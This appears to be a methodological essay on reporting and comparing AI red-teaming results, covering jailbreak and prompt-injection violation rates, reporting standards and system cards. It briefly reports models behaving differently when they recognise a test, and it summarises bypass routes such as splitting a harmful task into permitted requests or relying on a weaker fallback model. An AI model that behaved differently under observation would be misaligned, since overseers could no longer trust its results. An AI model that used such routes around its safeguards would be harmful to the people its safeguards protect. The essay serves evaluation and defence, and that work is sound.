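Chouldechova and colleagues end their paper with four recommendations. Testers should define what they are measuring, for example with a threat model. They should choose estimands that can be meaningfully compared, and check that complying with each request would break the stated rules. They should also report the judge's performance separately for each target system and, where relevant, each jailbreak method, and correct the violation rates if the judge's errors differ much between them.

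The other is STREAM, a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They treat red teaming as a different kind of evaluation, although they think many of the same considerations apply. They designed STREAM to grade only the reporting, so a developer could score well with a clear account of a bad test.

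| Item | Chouldechova and colleagues | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Partly, through the threat model | Yes, including active safeguards |
| Goals | Yes | Partly: number and type of questions, and the threat they relate to |
| Success criterion and judge | Yes, with errors for each target | Partly: how grading works and whether developers compared the judge with others, but not errors for each model |
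| Unit | Partly: a precise estimand, but no fixed numbers of attempts | Partly: number of runs, and statistics such as the mean or maximum |
| Attacker | Partly, through the threat model | Partly: how testers drew out the model's abilities |
| Effort of every attacker | No | No |
| Payment | No | No |
| Stopping and patches | No | No |
| Uncertainty | Partly, through reliable estimates | Yes |
| Reference model | No | Partly: a human baseline or another point of comparison |

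The items on effort, payment and stopping therefore have no precedent in either text, nor do reporting success at 1, 10 and 100 and using a reference model to measure the attacker. These items follow from the distortions in published tests, but no outside body has reviewed them. The items on goals and judges come largely from Chouldechova and colleagues, and those on the target and uncertainty come largely from STREAM.

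STREAM also covers information that the ten items don't. Developers should state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, which findings would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. They should also say how long they had to interpret the results before release and whether anyone disagreed about them. A developer that uses a violation rate to justify releasing a model should report all of this too. STREAM may change, since *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared it with three developers' reports partly to learn which items are hard to implement.

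NIST has published several relevant drafts. One from January 2026, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers how to choose and run benchmarks and how to analyse and report the results. It doesn't cover red teaming by people, though NIST expects to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. NIST's list of AI announcements in early December included no final version.

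The newest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is dated November 24 and is open for comment until February 22, 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.) Uplift studies measure how much better people perform a task with a system than with, say, an internet search. They could eventually help testers decide how much assistance should count as a violation.

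Two other NIST documents would help with individual items. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) proposes standard terms for attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge, which testers could use in place of vague words like "expert". NIST AI 800-3 argues for measuring uncertainty with generalised linear mixed models, a family of statistical models that includes the Rasch model. On data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, these mixed models often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

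The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works on methods for testing advanced AI and has ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) offers advice to independent evaluators but explicitly excludes red teaming, even automated tests of refusals, and also omits the interpretation of results.

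Some of its advice still applies to red teaming. Evaluators should always score different models' outputs in the same way, but they needn't always use the same prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may lead them to badly underestimate what another can do. This suggests that two models should face the same judge and the same effort budget, while the attacker remains free to adapt to each. Sending both models identical messages would look fairer but could hide one model's weaknesses. The network also advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

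ISO/IEC is developing two documents on red teaming. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* will give guidance on planning and carrying out red-team assessments, and DIN, the German standards institute, still lists it as a project. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* looks more relevant to reporting. It covers red teaming of systems that take text prompts and produce text, along with methods for interpreting results and good practice in documentation. A working group has prepared a draft. If Part 8 requires testers to record effort and stopping rules, much of the list above could become an application of it.

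The Frontier Model Forum's proposed rating grades known jailbreaks, so it would complement a violation rate but couldn't replace one.

### Objections

Publishing more about a test could help attackers, but most of the ten items, such as the stopping rule and the count of successes, carry little risk because they contain no attack. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave sensitive details, like the wording of goals on chemical weapons, out of the public report and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute. The report would then include a statement from that body.

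This doesn't remove all the risk. A criminal could learn from the entry for Heron 2 that the model is more likely to help with fraud than with chemical weapons. Anyone with an account could find that out in an afternoon, but the news that three people had found a universal cyber jailbreak, one of them in six hours, might encourage others to look for it. The laboratory could wait for a patch before publishing, but the entry would then describe a system that no longer exists. Readers also can't check the counts in results that only an outside body has seen.

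A second worry is that developers will train their models on any test that becomes standard. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of whether benchmarks measure what they should, recommends preparing for such contamination. But a reporting standard fixes only what testers disclose, so they can write new goals every time. Testers can then use the reference model to check whether the new goals are easier. Suppose the attacker's success at 100 against the reference model rises from 60% on the old goals to 75% on the new ones, which doubles the odds of success. If Heron 2 hasn't changed, its rate should rise from 30% to about 46%, so a result of 46% would be no reason for alarm.

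NIST is moving in this direction for other kinds of test. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it has drafted a method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text.

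However, a laboratory that attacks a model through the developer's API reveals its secret goals to the developer, so it must either trust the developer not to train on them or use each set only once. Attackers can also practise on the reference model, so testers will need to replace it from time to time, and attack the old and new reference models together at least once to link the scales.

Several items, such as the payment rule and the model version, are facts that the testers already know and can write down in minutes. Most of the work is in attacking the models and reading the attempts. If a reader takes two minutes per attempt, and two people read each one, the Heron 2 test would need about 328 hours of reading and 277 hours of attacks. The reference model accounts for 264 of those 605 hours, or 44%.

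The laboratory could cut the reading for the reference model from about 221 hours to 55 by attacking it on a random 50 of the 200 goals, but the comparison would be less precise. The laboratory could also reuse the reference results for every other model it tests with the same attackers and goals at about the same time. Even so, a small group may have the resources for only the minimum set, and its rates will then be hard to compare with anyone else's. The International Network considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

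Finally, a standard may give an official look to a number that people will misuse. A company can also cheat on an official test, as Volkswagen did on diesel emissions, a case McCaslin and colleagues cite. The ten items don't add up to a score, which helps a little. Testers can also supply a short, quotable sentence that includes the main conditions: "With 100 attempts per goal, an automated attacker with an ordinary account achieved 30% of 200 harmful goals against Heron 2 and 60% against the reference model."

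Heron 2's developer would probably still prefer to quote 2.65%, and a competitor would prefer 30%. Both figures are correct. Testers can limit this kind of selection by naming their main measure before they see any results, as medical researchers do when they register a trial. They can't stop others from quoting the most convenient figure in a headline, but they can make the other figures easy to find.

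## Developers' published evaluations checked against the standard

In September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards against helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to approved users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both describes the jailbreak and prompt-injection tests in enough detail to check against the minimum set of ten items.

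The grades below apply only to that card. They don't cover cards from OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI or the developers of open-weight models, or the card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on November 9. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the 5.2 card, which has sections on the same subjects.

| Item | Cyber jailbreaks (pp. 55–58) | Prompt injection (pp. 81–89) |
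|---|---|---|
| Target | Partly: version and safeguards, but no test dates | Partly: version, safeguards, tools and thinking mode, but no test dates |
| Goals | Partly: kinds of task, and tasks added or removed, but not the number of each kind | Partly: number of scenarios and origin of the attacks, but not the number of each kind |
| Success criterion and judge | Partly: automatic checks and a review of claimed breaks, but no error rates | Partly: an automatic checker for the browser test, but no error rates |
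| Unit | Partly: up to 400 calls per run and eight runs per model, but no success at 1, 10 and 100 | Partly: success at 1, 10 and 15, at 1 and 10, or at 1 and 200, depending on the test |
| Attacker | Partly: the automated attacker's access and methods, but not the number of people | Partly: how Gray Swan trained its attacker, but not the number or experience of the people who wrote attacks |
| Effort | Partly: total hours or requests for two outside firms | Partly: attempts per scenario, but not the work of developing the attacks |
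| Payment | Absent | Absent |
| Stopping and patches | Partly: a call limit for the automated attacker, but no rule for people and no patch dates | Partly: fixed numbers of attempts, but nothing on patches |
| Uncertainty | Partly: error bars for the automated test, but no account of how Anthropic calculated them | Partly: counts for some results, but no intervals in the text or tables |
| Reference model | Stated: earlier Claude models took the same automated test | Stated: earlier Claude models took the same tests |

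Some of these gaps exist because Anthropic didn't publish information that must be available. Anthropic must know when it ran its tests, and Gray Swan must have counted the successes in each scenario, because it reports how many scenarios had at least one. Other gaps exist because nobody ran the tests, and Anthropic is open about several of these. For example, Gray Swan didn't test the Chinese model Qwen 3.8 on tasks with a graphical interface, and nobody could test Fable 5.1 without thinking because it can't be switched off. Readers can't tell whether anyone measured the judges' error rates.

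### Eleven candidate breaks, none counted

Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. Each task required a working exploit for a publicly known software flaw. The firm reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that none was an exploit obtained from Fable 5.1 alone.

In one of the 11 cases, the model found and patched a flaw, which Anthropic's policy allows. In the other ten, the testers divided the task into requests that the policy also allows. Six of those ten cases produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only after a weaker model supplied critical steps.

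Anthropic's criterion concerns what Fable 5.1 does by itself, but another developer could reasonably count those four cases as violations, since a real attacker can use two models. The card describes all 11 cases, so readers can apply either rule, which they can't do with most reports.

The developer still decides which breaks count, which is a problem. SecurityWeek reports a similar case, in which Anthropic rejected an outside researcher's claimed jailbreak of Fable 5. The company found that some outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. Anthropic may well have been right both times, but an independent judge would make such decisions easier to trust.

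Trajectory Labs also found no universal jailbreak. If the chance of finding one was the same in every hour, 74 hours without success would mean, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes at least 25 hours on average. But the card doesn't give the number of testers, and one person working for 74 hours could find more than 15 people working for five hours each.

In a separate test, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, got useful answers to none of 100 harmful questions and two of 100 dual-use questions. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its success rate for harmful questions is about 3%, which applies only to this attacker and similar questions. The number of attempts per question (*k*) is not reported.

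### When another model answers

Many of the successful prompt injections in Fable 5.1's results were against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's products can pass a request to Opus 4.8 when a filter flags it as possible cyber misuse. In the September card, Anthropic included this fallback in all its prompt-injection tests for the first time, because its users will encounter it.

If a share *f* of requests goes to the fallback model, the violation rate of the whole system is

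*r* = *f* × *q*_fallback + (1 − *f*) × *q*_direct

where each *q* is the success rate on the requests that one of the models answered. In the harder of two coding tests, attacks succeeded 56.87% of the time. About 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every success came from these. None of the attacks worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The success rate against Opus 4.8 was therefore about 0.57/0.64, or 89%.

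The 56.87% rate depends on how easy Opus 4.8 is to hijack and how often the filter sends requests to it. If the filter had sent half as many, and Fable 5.1 had resisted the attacks in the rest, the rate would have been about 28%. But Fable 5.1 might not have resisted them, because the filter didn't choose requests at random, and the ones it sent to Opus 4.8 may have contained attacks that would also have worked on Fable 5.1.

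The browser test shows the same pattern. Opus 4.8 took over as the fallback in about 11% of 1,100 attempts. Roughly 17% of those attempts succeeded, compared with just under 1% of the rest, and they accounted for 20 of the 29 successes. On Gray Swan's external benchmark, the fallback made no visible difference. Attacks succeeded once in 1,653 runs with a fallback and four times in 5,471 runs without one.

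A safeguard against one kind of misuse can make another kind of attack more successful. Anthropic says it gave Fable 5's filter a larger "safety margin" than earlier models had, so a request must look very clearly safe to get through. This should reduce cyber jailbreaks, but if it also sends more harmless coding work to a model that is easier to hijack, the prompt-injection rate could rise. Anthropic acknowledges this interaction and is working on it.

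The combined rate is the relevant one for someone using the product, while someone studying the model needs the separate rates. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing enough information to calculate both.

Even without a fallback, the setting in which models are tested can reverse their ranking. In a test of plain harmful requests with no jailbreak, Fable 5.1 gave harmful help 5.33% of the time and Opus 5 3.66% of the time through the API with no system prompt. On Anthropic's chat website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, the rates were 0.47% for Fable 5.1 and 1.46% for Opus 5.

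### Headline numbers in full

The table restates some headline numbers with their conditions. The two OpenAI figures come from outlets other than OpenAI. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports one for a model from October, and Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* quotes one for an older model.

| Headline number | What it means |
|---|---|
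| Fable 5.1, external benchmark: 1.0% | With 15 attempts at a scenario, using fixed attacks that had worked on several other models, an attacker has a 1.0% chance of success on average, with misuse filters on and prompt-injection detectors off. |
| Fable 5.1, coding: 56.87% | An automated attacker that had trained on the same 40 scenarios made 200 attempts at each, and 56.87% of all attempts succeeded, with misuse filters on and prompt-injection detectors off. |
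| Fable 5.1, browser: 0% | An automatic checker found no success in ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios, using attacks developed against Opus 4.7, with all safeguards on. |
| GPT-6 Sol, indirect injection: 97.13% | The model resisted 97.13% of the indirect attacks in OpenAI's test. |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, jailbreaks: 0.878 | OpenAI's grader judged 87.8% of answers not unsafe, on jailbroken requests that remained after OpenAI removed those that all its models consistently handled safely. |

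The first two descriptions don't mention a judge because Anthropic doesn't explain how Gray Swan decided whether an attack had succeeded. The fourth is short because readers can't tell from a percentage alone who attacked, how often, or which safeguards were on.

Even a careful description can leave the unit unclear. On the external benchmark, the attack success rate against Fable 5 was 0.6% at one attempt. But Anthropic also reports that attacks succeeded in 1.13% of the runs that went to a fallback model and 1.43% of the rest. An average over all runs would fall between those two figures, so the 0.6% must have been calculated another way. Gray Swan may have given each scenario equal weight regardless of its number of runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain the difference in the card.

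The zero in the browser test should also be reported with an interval. If the 1,100 attempts were independent, the upper limit would be about 0.27%. If the ten attempts at each scenario always succeeded or failed together, it would be about 2.7%. The test used attacks written for another model, so neither limit applies to an attacker who adapts to Fable 5.1 and its safeguards.

The 1.0% figure is based on five successes in 7,124 runs. Treating the runs as independent gives an interval of 0.02% to 0.16% for the success rate of a single attempt. But 7,124 is nearly four times the benchmark's 1,804 attacks, which suggests that Gray Swan ran most attacks four times. The five successes could then have come from as few as two attacks, and the true uncertainty would be larger.

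### Two conversions

The best comparison between developers in the September card uses that external benchmark, Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI), which Gray Swan developed with AI companies, the UK government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. It has 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another developer. The odds of success were about ten times higher against Gemini.

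These two figures don't need adjusting for the number of attempts, because Gray Swan used the same benchmark and number of attempts for both. However, Gray Swan tested Claude models without the detectors that Anthropic uses against prompt injection, while other developers' public systems may have included such protection. Such protection would favour Gemini, so it can't explain why Claude did better.

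Selection is a harder problem, and Anthropic handles it well. The attacks come from contests, and a model targeted in those contests will do worse because people wrote attacks specifically for it. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models the contests didn't target, even though this meant dropping some older ones.

A comparison with Qwen 3.8 does need a conversion, because Qwen didn't face the computer-use scenarios. Fable 5.1's success rates at 15 attempts were 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. If *g* is the weight of computer use in the overall rate and *c* is the weight of coding, then

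4.1*g* + 0.3*c* = 1.0

Since *g* and *c* can't add up to more than 1, *g* must be between about 18% and 24%. Computer use therefore makes up roughly a fifth of the benchmark but accounts for most of Fable 5.1's overall rate. Without it, the rate is between 0.0% and 0.3%, whatever the exact weights. The figure comparable to Qwen's rate is therefore at most 0.3%, not the overall 1.0%. Using the overall rate would make Fable 5.1 look at least three times easier to break than it was on the tasks both models faced.

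Both comparisons rely on one organisation having tested both models. Converting between figures from two developers' own tests is much harder. The most comparable results are GPT-6 Sol's for indirect attacks and Fable 5.1's on the IPI benchmark, since both measure prompt injection.

OpenAI reports that 97.13% of attacks on GPT-6 Sol failed, so the violation rate is 2.87%. Fable 5.1's rate for one attempt is about 0.07%. If OpenAI also counted single attempts, GPT-6 Sol's rate is about 41 times Fable 5.1's.

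The conversion fails at the third step because the two tests used different attacks, and no reference model was run on both to show which set was stronger. If OpenAI's attacks were much stronger, GPT-6 Sol could even be the more robust model.

One model tested in both evaluations would be enough for a rough comparison. TechRepublic reported that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks. If OpenAI used the same test for both models, the odds of a successful attack on GPT-6 Sol were about 0.75 times the odds for GPT-5.6 Sol. If, hypothetically, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 4% of single attempts in Gray Swan's benchmark, then under the Rasch model GPT-6 Sol would fail on about 3.0%, which readers could compare with Fable 5.1's 0.07%. But in the text of its card, Anthropic names only one rival when giving results, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and says that most others were between 24% and 53%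 at 15 attempts.

Readers could also convert the GPT-5.2 Instant score to a failure rate for the full set of requests if OpenAI published the share it kept. If OpenAI kept half and the model would have passed the rest, the 12.2% failure rate would become 6.1%.

Fixing a model during testing can complicate comparisons, even between two models from one developer. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and bases this claim partly on a programme of testing "and remediation". If OpenAI fixed weaknesses during that programme, the early results don't describe the system it released.

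### Anthropic's results over time

Anthropic has published results on similar tests for several generations of Claude. For each system card, it usually reruns the tests on some earlier models, so comparisons within a card are fairly sound. Trends that readers infer by combining the newest model's figure from each card are less sound.

The browser test is the clearest example. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 2.06% of 389 scenarios. In April, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for another model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 8*, part of an online summary of that card, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 80.41% of 148 environments and against Mythos Preview in only one.

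Opus 4.6's measured hijacking rate rose 39-fold in two months because the test had changed, possibly because the new attacks were developed against Opus 4.6, as the September attacks were against Opus 4.7. That would make Opus 4.6 look unusually weak and its successor's improvement unusually large. The September test has 110 environments, so it isn't a continuation of either earlier version.

The coding results seem to show the opposite trend. VentureBeat reported that all 200 prompt injection attempts against Opus 4.6 failed, and *Section 8* gives 0.0% for Mythos Preview with extended thinking. Fable 5.1's rate in September was 9.26%, and about 95% of the requests went to Opus 4.8. Since Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, either Anthropic's models had become less robust or the attacks had become stronger. Running the September attacks on Opus 4.6 would help settle which.

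Anthropic then reported a second set of coding results, the one with the 56.87% rate, in which Gray Swan used a stronger version of Shade on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic ran both versions on the same models, which is the right way to change a test. The results show how many times higher the odds of success became with the new attacker:

| Model | Old attacker | New attacker | Increase in odds |
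|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, thinking | 9.26% | 56.87% | 13-fold |
| Fable 5, thinking | 9.70% | 86.87% | 62-fold |
| Opus 5, thinking | 2.68% | 90.93% | 364-fold |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 3.61% | 84.94% | 151-fold |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 0.3% | 19.47% | about 80-fold |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 0.15% | 40.30% | about 450-fold |

The increase varies from 13-fold to about 450-fold across the rows, though it would be the same in every row if the Rasch model held. No single factor can therefore convert old results into new ones. The ranking also changes, since Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 with the old attacker but less safe with the new one.

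The fallback explains part of this, because the share of Fable 5.1's requests that went to Opus 4.8 fell from 95% to 64%. It can't explain the difference between the two Sonnet 5 rows, since none of Sonnet 5's requests went to a fallback model in the first test and Anthropic reports none in the second. Attackers can evidently improve much more against one configuration than another. The reference-model method depends on the same assumption, so it could fail for the same reason. Using several reference models would at least show when the assumption fails.

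The new attacker was a demanding test because it had trained on the scenarios it attacked. Anthropic plans to use the new version as its main coding benchmark instead of continuing to quote the 9.26%. With the prompt-injection detectors on, Fable 5.1's rate fell from 56.87% to 12.80%, the lowest in the comparison. But the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the detectors.

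Anthropic has also changed its external benchmark. Until April it used ART, which appears in the Claude Opus 4.5 launch chart. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, another page of the online summary, describes ART as having 19 scenarios. *Section 8* gives success rates of 4.8% and 6.1% at 100 attempts for Mythos Preview's two thinking settings. Anthropic has since moved to the IPI benchmark, and in September it added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, more than a third of the total.

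The new results stop at 15 attempts, which makes Fable 5.1's 1.0% look better beside Mythos Preview's older 6.1%. If each attempt against Fable 5.1 had an independent 0.07% chance of success, the rate would be 1.0% at 15 attempts and 6.8% at 100. The true rate at 100 could be lower if some scenarios are much harder than others. The attacks also differ between the two sets of results, so the published rates don't show that either model is more robust.

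The September card reports 14 scenarios in the computer-use test, the same number that Opus 4.6's published rates implied, so the test seems to have stayed the same size. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts (0.07%). The two successes were in different scenarios, so the rate by scenario is 14%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 43%.

Errors in a test's settings can also make a trend unreliable. Gray Swan found that runs of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had used thinking, because the API's default had changed. Anthropic disclosed this and corrected the results. It also removed two tasks from its in-house jailbreak test, added seven and upgraded the model that checks for cheating, then retested three earlier models along with Fable 5.1. The rerun figures should replace the old ones.

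OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, has a useful change log, with entries dated September 9 that describe the company's revisions. One revision adds that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The April card for Mythos Preview also has a dated change log. If every change to a test set, attacker or judge had an entry like this, readers could see where results stop being comparable over time without checking the cards against each other page by page.

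Rerunning older models doesn't correct for changes in how well models recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's audits of general behaviour, in which investigators look for signs inside the model that it is treating the situation as a test. This awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts and 35% of Mythos 5.1's. cheema argues that Anthropic provides little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. The audits weren't red-team tests, but if awareness also rises in red-team tests, a newer model's violation rate could fall even though the model is no harder to attack in ordinary use.

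## The same models tested by different organisations

Anthropic tested its own models and decided what counted as a violation. Several outside organisations now publish violation rates too, and some have tested the same models. If two testers get different rates for the same version of a model with the same safeguards, the difference must come from the tests. The testers might still agree on which models are easiest to break, which is all many readers want to know.

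### Three outside tests

Two of the benchmarks on Gray Swan's tracker measure how well safeguards hold against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. The attacks include both single messages and longer conversations. Each benchmark covers 54 models and reports the chance of a break in one attempt. These are three of the newest results:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
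| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them differ. Gemini 4 Neon's rate is about four times as high as GPT-6.2 Astra's for chemical weapons and about twice as high for biological weapons.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces the Safety Index, which the benchmarking firm launched on December 1. The index covers 56 models and combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which checks whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. It starts with harms that almost everyone condemns. The firm tests closed models through the developers' services, but runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety filters, because a motivated attacker could do the same.

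The index also rewards models for answering harmless requests, so its score can't be converted into a violation rate. Suppose the score were an average in which refusing harmful requests counted twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 72% of harmless ones would score 90. A model that refused 90% and answered 90% would get the same score, although it would fail to refuse ten times as many harmful requests. The refusal rate, which Artificial Analysis also charts, is better for comparison with other tests.

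The third test covers cyber misuse. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, ran 1,849 human-written prompts against six models in September. The prompts used 20 tactics, and each was a single message. A language model judged an answer a violation if it served attack rather than defence and was specific enough to act on. An open-weight model did worst, giving violating answers to 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model did so on less than 16%, and the best two on less than 1%.

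When Scale's graders review whole conversations, they rate the request before they read the answer, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent request look malicious. They also consider partial answers together, so a model fails if three harmless-looking replies combine to make a working attack tool. Anthropic's reviewers used a narrower rule when they rejected jailbreaks that testers had assembled from permitted requests, so the two companies could score the same conversation differently. Scale's 1,849 prompts were single messages, so the rule about partial answers couldn't affect the 44% figure.

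### Matching the models

Oathout and colleagues don't name the six models, so readers can't compare their rates with another tester's rates for the same models. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does audits and investigations for Congress, also didn't disclose which results came from which model. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO's covert testers got a feasible attack plan from each of the four platforms in under 12 hours, but GAO identifies them in the results only as Platforms A to D. GAO also gave two platforms a bombing scenario and the other two an attack on the electrical grid, so even with the names, a reader could compare only platforms that had the same scenario.

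Three other sources name their models. *FrontierBreach*, from the security firm PromptArmor, gives rates for 22 models. PromptArmor plants attacks in realistic office tasks and checks whether an AI agent does serious damage, such as leaking data. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* scores models on how well they resist common jailbreaks and prompt injections, with higher scores for safer models. 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings* counts how many exploits found by human researchers work on each model.

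The table lists models that at least two outside organisations tested under the same version name. Percentages are attack success rates. The other figures are safety scores, where higher is better.

| Model | FAR.AI | PromptArmor | F5 Labs | Other testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 77.0% of expert's jailbreaks universal | 91.4% | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No universal jailbreak | 33.3% | | |
| Claude Opus 5 | | 10.0% | 93.05 | |
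| Qwen 3.8-Max | | 30.5% | 92.31 | |
| Grok 4.7 | | 33.3%, medium effort | 93.31, high effort | |
| GPT-5.4 | | | 93.21 | 0DIN: 35.5%. Cisco: 2.74% for single messages, 24.68% for conversations |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | | | | 0DIN: 13.5%. Gray Swan's agent benchmark: 8.3% at one attempt |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% to 100% | | | Ubicloud: 93.5 |

The rates for the same model vary widely. For GPT-5.4, the highest is 13 times the lowest. Most of the rows also mix different kinds of attack. FAR.AI looked for jailbreaks that would make GPT-5.6 Sol help a malicious user, while PromptArmor tried to make the model act against its own user. A model could easily resist the first kind of attack but not the second.

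OpenAI's own rate for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.77%, is more comparable to PromptArmor's 33.3%. PromptArmor labels its results *k* = 5. If that means success within five attempts, and OpenAI counted single attempts, OpenAI's rate would rise to at most 17.5% over five attempts. The number of attempts could therefore explain only about half of PromptArmor's figure. The rest must come from stronger attacks, different tasks, different settings or a different way of counting successes.

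Comparisons across testers need to match exact model versions. Grok 4.5 was the weakest of FAR.AI's four models, while Grok 4.7 was the third safest on F5's list. PromptArmor tested both and found that the newer version's rate was 58 percentage points lower, so much of the difference between FAR.AI's and F5's results may reflect a real improvement in the model. The table leaves out PromptArmor's 51.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 because Struppek and colleagues published their results on DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May, and the later version may have different safeguards.

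Different tests can also share a name. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* contains results from a public leaderboard that sends each of the benchmark's 400 harmful requests directly to the model. The original HarmBench applies 16 attack methods to the requests and uses a different judge, so a model could refuse nearly every request on the leaderboard and still do badly on the original.

Violation rates also depend on how a study counts filtered prompts. Ubicloud excludes any prompt that the provider blocks before it reaches the model, and reports those prompts separately. If a filter blocks 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts and the model answers ten of the rest, the violation rate is 10% under this rule and 1% if blocked prompts are included. Claude Fable 5's API blocked all of FAR.AI's plain harmful requests, so Ubicloud's rule would have left no prompts in that test from which to calculate a rate.

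### Whether the rankings agree

A rank correlation measures how similarly two testers order the same models. It is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

PromptArmor and F5 tested three of the same models. PromptArmor's order, from safest to least safe, is Claude Opus 5, Qwen 3.8-Max, then Grok 4.7. F5's order is Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 5, then Qwen 3.8-Max. The differences in rank are 1, 1 and 2, so Σ*d*² is 6 and ρ is −0.5.

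The negative correlation is almost no evidence of disagreement. With three models, a correlation of −0.5 or lower would occur half the time even if the testers' results were unrelated. F5's three scores also lie within one point of each other, and PromptArmor's rates for Qwen and Grok differ by less than their margins of error. The only clear gap is in PromptArmor's results, where Claude Opus 5 did about 20 points better than Qwen and Grok. Grok's higher effort setting in F5's test may also have affected its rank.

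F5 lists only its ten best models, which makes agreement with other testers harder to find. Two testers could agree on which models are weakest and still rank the best ones differently, because the best ones are so close together. FAR.AI and PromptArmor both tested a very weak model, Grok 4.5, and a stronger one, GPT-5.6 Sol, and both found Grok 4.5 easier to break.

A useful estimate of how closely two testers' rankings agree needs many more models. If the testers had ten models in common and a rank correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.95. With 40, it would run from about 0.64 to 0.89. Gray Swan's 54 models and Artificial Analysis's 56 may overlap enough to give a useful estimate. Someone should match the model versions and settings, then calculate the correlation between Gray Swan's break rates and the Safety Index's refusal rates.

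Rankings probably survive some differences in method better than rates do. A judge that has the same error rates on every model will change the measured violation rates but, on average, keep their order, provided it flags violations more often than harmless answers. A stronger attacker will also preserve the order if it multiplies the odds of success by the same factor for every model. But judges can err more on one model's answers than on another's, and Gray Swan's newer attacker improved far more against some Claude models than others.

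Changing the kind of attack is more likely to change how models rank than changing the tester. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's prompt-injection test. PromptArmor found much the same, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 2.4% and Gemini 4 Argon at 4.3%, the two lowest rates on its list. Yet Gemini 4 Neon did worse than both GPT-6.2 models on Gray Swan's chemical and biological tests. These are different Gemini 4 models, so the evidence is suggestive at best, but results may agree more between two firms testing the same threat than between one firm's tests of different threats.

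### The disagreement over GPT-5.4

The organisations disagree most about the rank of GPT-5.4. F5 places it fourth in its top ten for safety, while 0DIN ranks it as the most vulnerable of 26 models. In 0DIN's test, 492 of 1,385 exploits (35.5%) worked on it, nearly five times the average rate of 7.2%.

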